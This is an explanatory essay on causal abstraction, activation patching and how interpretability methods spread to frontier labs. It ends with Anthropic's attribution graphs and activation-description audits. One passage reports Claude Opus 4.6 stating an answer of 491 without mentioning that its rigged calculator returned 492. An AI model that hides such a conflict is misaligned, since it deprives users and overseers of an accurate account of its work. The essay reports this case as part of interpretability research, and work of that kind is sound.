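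However, even the RevNet stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, although the theorem implies that a suitable mapping should exist. When trained on 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them, apparently because it could memorize the answers for that many examples but not for 1.28 million.

The second task was to complete sentences in which one of two names is repeated. The proposed variable was the order of the names, and the models were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But with a RevNet, the researchers reached perfect IIA on models of every size before those models had been trained.

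They also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA throughout, while RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The orthogonal matrix came close to it only once the model was fully trained.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the results for untrained models don't follow from it. Under the exact definition, a model that gives wrong answers without any swap doesn't implement the algorithm. Its IIA can still be high, because a flexible mapping can control what the model outputs after a swap. Checking ordinary accuracy first would rule out these models.

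A stricter test used different names for training and testing. The RevNet had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, but its IIA was low with new names. It had probably learned to make the model output particular names rather than finding a general representation of their order.

### Can a rock run a program?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to program states, the requirement is trivial. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical states in a minute. We could label the first "step 1" of a program, the second "step 2" and so on, and claim that the rock had run the program.

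One reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement, which our labels for the rock don't meet. Each component of the program's state must correspond to a part of the physical system, and those parts must have the same causal relations to each other as the components do.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, since researchers can use interventions to test what would have happened. But the mapping for the true-and-true network also gives the right result after every swap. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

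They largely accept its conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed mappings. If every mapping is allowed, networks that meet the assumptions implement every algorithm for their task. They would keep this as a minimal definition, because each such mapping gives real control over the network. With our mapping for the true-and-true network, for example, someone could set "equal" to either value and get the predicted answer every time.

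But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior. Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It computes the final answer directly from all four objects and also records whether the left pair matches, but it never uses that record. Under a suitable translation, the circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results.

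The translation computes the right pair's result from the left pair's result and the final answer. If the left pair matches and the final answer is "true", the right pair must match too. If we then change the left result to "different", the translation keeps the right result at "same" and changes the final answer to "false", as the algorithm requires. But we had to overwrite the final answer directly, because changing only the record of the left pair does nothing.

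Geiger and colleagues argue that such a description may give us control without being a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we'd expect her to solve it with up and down arrows too. We can't use the lookup mapping for the true-and-true network to predict anything about inputs outside its table.

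### How well this answers the theorem

This is a reasonable account of what we want from an explanation, but it doesn't show that passing the interventions is enough. It also relies partly on an overstatement by Geiger and colleagues, who write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the required mappings. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the networks did learn mappings for the other two algorithms on that task, and for the order of names in Pythia.

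Their emphasis on generalization has better support. The RevNet mapping failed on new names. In the Alpaca study, the alignment found in a model with random weights also failed every transfer test, while rotations learned on the trained model still worked. In both cases, a change that shouldn't affect the algorithm showed that the mapping had fitted something else.

Researchers have to test a mapping on inputs that change something the algorithm ignores, such as the names, the wording or the currency of a price. Success on held-out examples isn't enough, because the RevNets achieved that too. Geiger and colleagues don't specify how far a mapping has to generalize. They expect a mapping to generalize if it uses representations "native to how the system works", but they leave open which mappings do. They suggest that the answer may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task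 to task.

### Several algorithms for one network

A network can also fit more than one algorithm without fitting all of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* summarizes *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

If two algorithms are rival accounts of the same steps, a high IIA for one is no reason to reject the other. This problem doesn't arise if one algorithm is just a coarser version of the other, as in the Alpaca study. Researchers who test only one algorithm won't notice the problem, so they should at least run the same search on a rival and look for inputs on which the two predict different results after a swap.

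One response is that the verdict depends on what we mean by a cause. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* attributes this point to Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald's *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) and to Wu and colleagues' reply on the subspace illusion. Agreeing in advance which changes to a network count as interventions on a variable could help against the theorem, because researchers then couldn't decide, one combination at a time, which activations a swap should produce. But such an agreement would itself restrict the mapping, and would need its own justification.

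Newer measures don't remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues concede that their causal abstraction error evaluates a supplied mapping and can't by itself rule out one made complicated enough to pass. Their measure makes it harder for such a mapping to pass, partly by requiring separate groups of neurons for separate variables and changing several variables at once. Lorenz and Tull's stricter definition also rules out some alignments, but its extra conditions concern how the network's parts are grouped, so it isn't obvious that they would limit how complicated the mapping can be.

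### What the linear restriction buys

A hypothesis can fail when the mapping is limited to rotations. The equality algorithm fails on the true-and-true network, and DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance on small random networks. Researchers can also compare layers, which they can't do if every layer scores close to 100%.

A plausible reason to prefer linear mappings is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so if a variable lies along a direction, the next layer can read it in one step. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb for brains. No weighted sum of the true-and-true network's activations could separate equal inputs from unequal ones. A later layer would still have to compute whether the inputs are equal, so it would be strange to claim that the hidden layer already stores this.

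This gives a reason to expect linear variables but doesn't guarantee them, since a network with many layers can decode a more complicated representation over several steps. Researchers have also found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, facts and grammar, but those studies assumed linearity from the start, so they show that some variables are linear without ruling out nonlinear ones.

The Pythia experiment offers more independent evidence, because the linear mapping's IIA roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. The researchers say they lean towards the linear hypothesis because of this, but can't justify that formally. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

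Known exceptions include small recurrent networks, described by Geiger and colleagues, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, so two occurrences of the same symbol lie along the same line, and a rotation can't put them in separate coordinates. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circle of months lies in a plane, and DAS can swap the whole plane, so it isn't an example.

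Using a linear map doesn't guarantee a correct result either, since the diagonal directions in the dispute over subspaces and the parasite features all came from linear maps.

Another option is to allow complex mappings but penalize their complexity. For a network that adds three digits, a lookup mapping like the one above needs an entry for each of the 999,000 pairs of different inputs, while a rotation of a 16-neuron layer needs only 256 numbers. Researchers proposed such penalties for probes, along with control tasks, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. The same question now applies to the competition entries that improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions.

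*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends choosing the type of mapping case by case, and using linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear features. This leaves failures such as Dalton's search for the carry in Olmo hard to interpret. A more flexible mapping wouldn't resolve this, because it might find a "carry" even if the model doesn't have one.

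## How did simpler patching reach the frontier labs?

Disputes about mappings matter less to researchers who copy whole activations, because they don't map those activations to an algorithm's variables. Between 2020 and 2024, this simpler patching spread from universities to a nonprofit AI safety group and to frontier labs, especially Google DeepMind. The DeepMind researchers knew about causal abstraction and explained in their papers how their aims and methods differed from it.

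### Two papers from April 2020

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues at Salesforce, Harvard, the Technion and Tel Aviv University took the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) from the study of cause and effect in medicine. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect on health that goes through the aspirin from the rest. In the paper, a neuron or an attention head plays the role of the aspirin.

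In their example, a model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change goes through one attention head, the researchers keep the word "nurse", give that head the activation it has in the "man" run, and measure how far the ratio moves. This is an activation patch with "man" as the source and "nurse" as the base. They found that much of the gender bias went through relatively few components.

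*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention in the same month. Geiger and Potts were at Stanford, and Richardson was at the Allen Institute for AI. They made the same kind of swap in BERT, but compared each result with the prediction of an algorithm for MoNLI, the sentence pairs about taxis and cars that the DAS experiments later used.

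Geiger and colleagues picked one location out of 36 candidates and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples. The largest set within which every swap matched the algorithm had 98 examples, less than 4% of the data. But they calculated that random effects would almost never produce a set larger than 20. They described their method as "not yet formally grounded" and connected it to the theory of causal abstraction the following year.

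### Causal tracing

The mediation approach led to two influential studies in 2022. Kevin Meng at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern led the first, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who had also worked on the gender bias study. They wanted to know where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

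1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

The source is the undamaged run and the base is a damaged run on the same prompt, so researchers don't have to write a second prompt.

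On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model is still processing the name, and built the ROME editing method to test this. Later work on subspace illusions showed that a successful edit is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

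### Path patching

A component can affect the output directly or by changing what later components do. Ordinary patching measures both effects together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate them. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, and one also worked at UC Berkeley.

In path patching, researchers change a component's activation only along chosen routes. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, they can do this for a direct connection by subtraction. If a later component normally receives $x$, they give it

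$$x - a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{source}},$$

where $a$ is the earlier component's output, and leave everything else that reads this output unchanged.

Wang and colleagues used this to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John. They took the source activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. Starting at the output, they found three attention heads that directly raise the right name's score and two that lower it. Then they patched the routes into the first three heads, found four more heads that influence where those three attend, and kept working backwards. The final circuit had 26 heads.

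The paper also states an algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers tested whether the 26 heads could do the task without the others, whether they had missed any heads, and whether each head was necessary, but they didn't test the algorithm by making matching swaps in it and the network. The circuit failed the hardest versions of the tests they ran. Some heads copied the name only after the researchers disabled the heads that normally do it, which made it harder to tell when the circuit was complete.

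### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and six others published a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Researchers replace every activation that can be replaced under their hypothesis and check whether the model still performs as well.

Suppose researchers hypothesize that only the carry matters at some location in the network. During a run on 17 + 25, they can replace the activation there with one from 38 + 46, because both sums carry. The answer should stay at 42, whereas the earlier interchange intervention on this sum should change it to 32. Causal scrubbing also gives every route through the network its own replacement input, so two components that normally receive the same information may get different versions of it.

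Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. Take a network in which one component adds the ones digits, another adds the tens, and the output combines them. Suppose the hypothesis, which is false, is that both components pass on the entire problem and the last step solves the copy from the first. Causal scrubbing can't reject this, because if the whole problem matters at both components, researchers may replace an activation only with one from the same problem, which changes nothing. An interchange intervention can. If the first component's activation on 30 + 47 is copied into the run on 17 + 25, the output should be 77 under the hypothesis, but the network gives 7 + 30 = 37.

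An example of the opposite case is a network that receives two numbers and should output the first. One component passes on both numbers. Another reads the second number from it and flips its sign, and the output adds the two components together, so the second number cancels. The hypothesis is that the first component holds the first number and that nothing else matters. If we copy that component from a run on (8, 3) into a run on (5, 2), the other component subtracts 3 instead of 2, and the output is 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, as predicted. The hypothesis passes every such swap. In causal scrubbing, the first component might come from (5, 9), which has the right first number, while the other gets its input from (4, 1). The output is then 5 + 9 − 1 = 13 instead of 5, which shows that the second number matters.

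This strictness takes a lot of computation, because the number of separate routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Researchers seem to have rarely run the full causal scrubbing algorithm after 2023, though lighter methods used parts of it. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of its authors, also co-wrote *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which presents path patching as rigorous but "sufficiently efficient to run on real models". Google DeepMind used a simplified version of causal scrubbing in 2023.

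### Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried these techniques on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for the GPT-2 model in Redwood's study. All seven authors, including Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard set of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The behavior therefore couldn't be studied in the smaller model.

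The researchers first calculated how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the score of the right letter at the last token. Out of 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. The most interesting components were heads that attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. These heads select the letter by comparing vectors, which the researchers could reduce to three dimensions without hurting performance on the original questions.

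Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out what those three dimensions represent. When both questions label their options A to D, the second option is always B, so patching between them can't show whether the heads use an option's position or its letter. They therefore changed the labels. With random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance that patching should have restored. With numbers, Chinchilla did badly on the task even without any patches, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. They concluded that the heads use a mixture of position in a list and the identity of particular letters. They wrote short pseudocode for the heads but warned that its variable names were only roughly correct.

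The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for some of the patching results. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually. Other components may have compensated for the change.

They considered DAS the existing method most similar to theirs. They had found their three dimensions by looking for the directions in which the vectors vary most, and only afterwards tested what those directions represented. They accepted that this might miss important subspaces, but expected it to make "pathological solutions" less likely than with DAS. Nanda helped demonstrate this problem with DAS later that year, in the paper on interpretability illusions. The team's decision not to use DAS was reasonable, at least for a first study of a model this large, but it left them without a precise test to separate position from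 letter. *MIB* later used DAS to separate the two in a much smaller model.

Nanda, who says he was neither a main contributor nor the main adviser, summarized the project on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that nothing fundamental broke at scale, but that the work was "a massive infra pain" and finding the circuit took many months of manual work. He became slightly more optimistic about studying small models, where experiments are much faster. The result supported patching, but the effort involved was a reason not to do it by hand on a frontier model again.

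### Estimating every patch at once

An exhaustive search needs a separate run of the model for each component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations that researchers could patch. At 1,000 runs per second, testing them all on a single pair of prompts would take a month.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Nanda described it in a 2022 post, writing up an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic, although other researchers had used similar formulas to remove unneeded parts of networks. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, studied its errors at Google DeepMind. For a component with activation $n$ and an output score $\mathcal{L}$, the estimated effect of the patch is

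$$\hat{I} = \big(n_{\text{source}} - n_{\text{base}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\,n = n_{\text{base}}}.$$

The estimated effect is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how quickly the score responds to small changes in that activation. If an activation would rise by 0.5 and the score rises at a rate of 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training networks, gives all the gradients, so the method needs three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

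The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate over the whole patch, which often isn't true of attention. Suppose an attention weight is the sigmoid of a number that the patch changes from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, so the estimated drop is only 0.02, and researchers would wrongly ignore this component. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

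Another error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are 1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, so the estimated total is only 0.01. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections.

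The researchers recommend using the estimates to decide which components to actually patch. False alarms then do little harm, because running the patch reveals them. Missed components are a greater risk, so the researchers also propose patching random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

In their tests, attribution patching found the important components with fewer runs than any alternative, and the corrections usually improved it further. But the tests covered only a few sets of prompts and Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, because checking the answers on a model as large as Chinchilla would have taken too much compute. The researchers also advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where the changes are larger and the estimate is probably worse. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*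 (2026), four components account for 80% of attribution patching's total error in GPT-2, which suggests that a few real patches could correct much of it.

The methods that grew out of the 2020 mediation study differ in what researchers change and what they measure:

| Method | What researchers change | What they replace it with | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | A neuron or head in the "nurse" run | Its value from the "man" run | Change in the ratio of "he" to "she" |
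| Causal tracing | An activation in a run with a noisy subject | Its value from the undamaged run | Recovered probability of the right word |
| Path patching | A head's output, along chosen routes only | Its output on a sentence with other names | Change in preference for the right name |
| Attribution patching | Nothing, since the patch is only estimated | The source's activation, in the formula | Estimated change in a chosen score |

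None of these measures involves an algorithm's prediction. The AtP\* paper cites the Stanford work and says its own aim is different. It looks for the components that matter, without investigating what they mean or whether they could be grouped into the variables of a simpler algorithm.

### People and tools

The techniques reached DeepMind partly through people who already worked together. In early 2023, Nanda and Tom Lieberum published *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a study of how a small network learns modular addition. Their co-authors included Chan, from the causal scrubbing project, and Jacob Steinhardt, from the Mary and John project. By July, Nanda and Lieberum had finished the Chinchilla study at DeepMind. In its acknowledgements, they thanked Goldowsky-Dill and Alexandre Variengien, who also worked on the Mary and John paper, for comments on a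 draft.

Open software made the methods easy to copy. Wang and colleagues released their code in Redwood's version of Easy-Transformer, a library that Nanda had started and later renamed TransformerLens. The library lets researchers read or overwrite any activation in an open model with a few lines of code. ARENA, a training program for people entering AI safety, teaches activation patching and path patching with TransformerLens and has participants reconstruct the Mary and John circuit. Nanda also wrote tutorials, including the 2024 guide to activation patching he wrote with Stefan Heimersheim.

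In October 2024, *The Same But Different* called path patching the field's most standard and widely accepted technique. It said the method's main advantage was its wide adoption, which lets researchers check new results against earlier ones. That is a sensible reason to choose a method, but it favors whichever method spreads first.

The public tools' own role in bringing patching into the labs is harder to show. For its Chinchilla work, DeepMind's team wrote its own code for small models, then extensively redesigned it for large ones. TransformerLens and the courses probably mattered more by training people who could later do such work inside a lab.

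## What do the labs use now, and how much of it comes from causal abstraction?

The answer depends on what counts as using causal abstraction. By the broad standard of Geiger and his co-authors, any lab that intervenes on activations uses it. That makes the question too easy. It helps to ask separately whether a lab's researchers do each of these things:

- overwrite or swap activations and see what changes;
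- write down an algorithm and report how often the network's output matches its predictions, as IIA does;
- run DAS to find a variable, or IIT to train one into a network;
- cite the Stanford group's papers.

Anthropic's papers from 2025 and 2026 describe many experiments that change activations, and at least one of the papers discusses the Stanford work. The documents examined don't show Anthropic's researchers running DAS or IIT, or reporting an IIA. But one of their tests is close to causal abstraction, though they reached it from a different starting point.

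### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind much of Anthropic's recent work on circuits. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output word.

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. As with a sparse autoencoder, nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them.
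2. Run the model on a prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. On this prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the model's output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features that hardly affect the output, then group similar ones by hand and label them.
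5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step is simple because the replacement is linear between features once the attention patterns are fixed. The input to a later feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which $h_t$ responds to it. Each term is one arrow in the graph. This resembles attribution patching, which also multiplies an activation (or a change in one) by a gradient, but the arrows connect features that people can often interpret.

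The researchers can draw the graph without a hypothesis and usually form one while reading it, whereas causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis.

### From Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

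To test this, they made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

This is very nearly an interchange intervention. The Dallas prompt is the base, the Oakland prompt is the source, and the algorithm finds the state and then its capital. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying their values from the source run. They needed larger values when the new features represented something other than a US state. They also don't report how often such swaps succeed across many pairs of prompts, which is what IIA measures.

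The choice of prompts is a bigger weakness. "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so a swap that transferred the finished answer would give the same result as one that transferred only the state. A source prompt such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is" would distinguish these cases. Its answer is "Los Angeles", so if the swap still made Haiku say "Sacramento" about Dallas, the features could hardly have carried the source's answer.

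Lindsey and colleagues have other evidence that the features represent the state. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the ones that lead the model to name a capital. The two-step account is therefore credible for this prompt, though they found that Haiku also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

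### How Anthropic scores the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn, measured how much every later feature changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly and 0 would mean no relationship.

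That is a good result, but some of the agreement is weak evidence. The researchers explain that a feature's direct effect on the next one is "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns stay fixed. Checking whether the effects then spread as the graph predicts is more informative. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of a word. When the researchers suppress A, B falls almost automatically, so only the changes in C and in the word's probability test the explanation.

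Another of their tests is closer to causal abstraction. They made the same change in the replacement and the original model, let both run, and compared the results. Causal abstraction is defined by the same kind of comparison, but between a model and an algorithm. One layer after the change, the effects in the two networks pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly.

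Ameisen and colleagues call this property "mechanistic faithfulness". They describe their replacement as "similar in spirit" to work on causal abstraction, but point out that such methods typically need a specified task or some other supervision, while the transcoder learns without either. They also list DAS, causal mediation analysis and activation patching among the most common techniques for refining a hypothesis by hand, but they built their own method for cases in which nobody has an algorithm to test.

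The replacement is much larger and harder to read than the algorithms in the Stanford papers. Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. A person still has to turn the graph into an explanation, and the bulk tests don't score that explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One group of features uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95. The paths in their account don't include a separate carry, the variable that researchers using DAS have struggled to find in other models.

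When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the ones. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. They warn readers not to take such "numerology" too seriously. Two trials are too few to establish the rule, but the researchers could have written it down and tested it on a few hundred sums to find out how often it holds.

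### Explanations in words

By 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also using another language model to describe activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training gives a description a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

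Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This confirmed the hypothesis without any intervention on activations.

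In another case, the user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491, and the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

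An interchange intervention would be a good way to test this explanation. A researcher could run the model on a different calculation, say one whose answer is 350, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the early answer into the original run. If the explanation is right, the model should report 350, even though the question and the calculator's output haven't changed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene on activations in two other experiments. In the first, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". They took the description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed every reference to the rabbit rhyme, so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "habit" became "house". They rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation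 $h$:

$$h^{*} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This method, which is closer to activation patching, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

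The other experiment is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the share of odd answers rose. The first experiment's edited description contained the new answer, "mouse," but this one didn't, so the edit can't have worked simply by promoting a word from the description.

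They compared the effect with that of a random vector, which is a weak control. A vector built from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stricter one. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and it didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

The predictions in both experiments were informal: a different rhyme in one and more odd numbers in the other. The related-work section mentions neither causal abstraction nor DAS. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present editing a description as simpler than activation patching because patching requires a second prompt. They also concede that the descriptions can't currently reveal which algorithm a model implements. The method is useful for deciding what to investigate before testing a stated algorithm, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

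### Does a global workspace do any work?

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a more theoretical claim, reporting that some representations in language models form a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of consciousness that compares the mind to a set of specialized processes with one shared channel. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the channel and the other processes use it. The researchers identified a small set of representations that a model can put into words, and reported that later computations use them.

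In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026), who work at universities in Hungary and Canada, developed a way to test claims of this kind. They tested small networks they had built, in which researchers can trace every route between the parts, rather than Anthropic's models. They call the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found "the natural next target".

In their main example, one module of a network stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the modules have to communicate. The first might send the name of the person holding the football, and the second would then look up where that person is. But if the first module also has access to people's locations, it might work out where the football is and send that, leaving the second to repeat it. Switching off the channel between them would ruin the answer in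 both cases.

He and Wu distinguish these possibilities with a swap. In the base run, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the source run, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They copy the first module's message from the source run into the base run.

| What the second module does with the message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Repeats a finished answer | Kitchen |
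| Looks up the person named in it | Hospital |

They first checked the test on networks built either to repeat or to look up, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to four trained networks, each with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules can communicate only through a shared workspace. The swap produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it.

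The best argument for the method comes from two networks that differ only in their training data. Both answer nearly every question correctly, and both fail without the channel. Patching with an ordinary pair of prompts has the same effect on both, because repeating the source's answer and looking up the person give the same result. "Sacramento" is ambiguous in the Dallas example for the same reason. When the prompts are chosen so that the three predictions differ, one network repeats the source's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other looks up the person in all 512.

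He and Wu also show that ablation can be misleading in the opposite direction. They trained two networks with a second route between the modules, so that either route was enough. Swapping the workspace's contents moved 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" type, so the networks were using it. But switching it off removed only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, because the networks could use the other route instead.

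A network can also have a shared workspace built in and not rely on it. He and Wu trained two networks of similar design in which one module could read all the facts. When they switched off everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct.

They ran one test on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first generates a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Swapping the representation of the name raised the number of answers that matched the lookup prediction from 12 to 71 out of 128. This shows that the test can work outside purpose-built networks, although the model is far smaller than frontier models and the researchers knew where to look.

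Testing the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe would require identifying which parts of the model read from it. This is harder in a large transformer because the same residual stream also carries all the model's other information, and other routes may compensate.

He and Wu's main score is the share of outputs that match what the stated process predicts after a swap, so it is effectively an IIA, though they don't call it that. They cite the Stanford group's papers and credit the idea of distinct predictions partly to Prakash and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose studies Geiger co-wrote. But they swap whole messages and don't need DAS. The part of causal abstraction they use is the requirement to say in advance which answer each explanation predicts.

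### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

At least some researchers at Google DeepMind have helped develop Anthropic's kind of attribution graph further. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the inner workings of language models, published replications and extensions of the method by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

OpenAI's clearest recent work on circuits is Gao and colleagues' study of weight-sparse transformers. They scored their mixed runs against the ordinary network's output, much as Anthropic compares a model with its replacement. In both cases, the researchers want a simpler network to respond like the original, and they don't write down an algorithm beforehand.

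These examples show a shared interest in replacing a model with something more readable. DeepMind or OpenAI could also be running DAS on its own models without publishing the results, so the examples don't establish whether either lab does.

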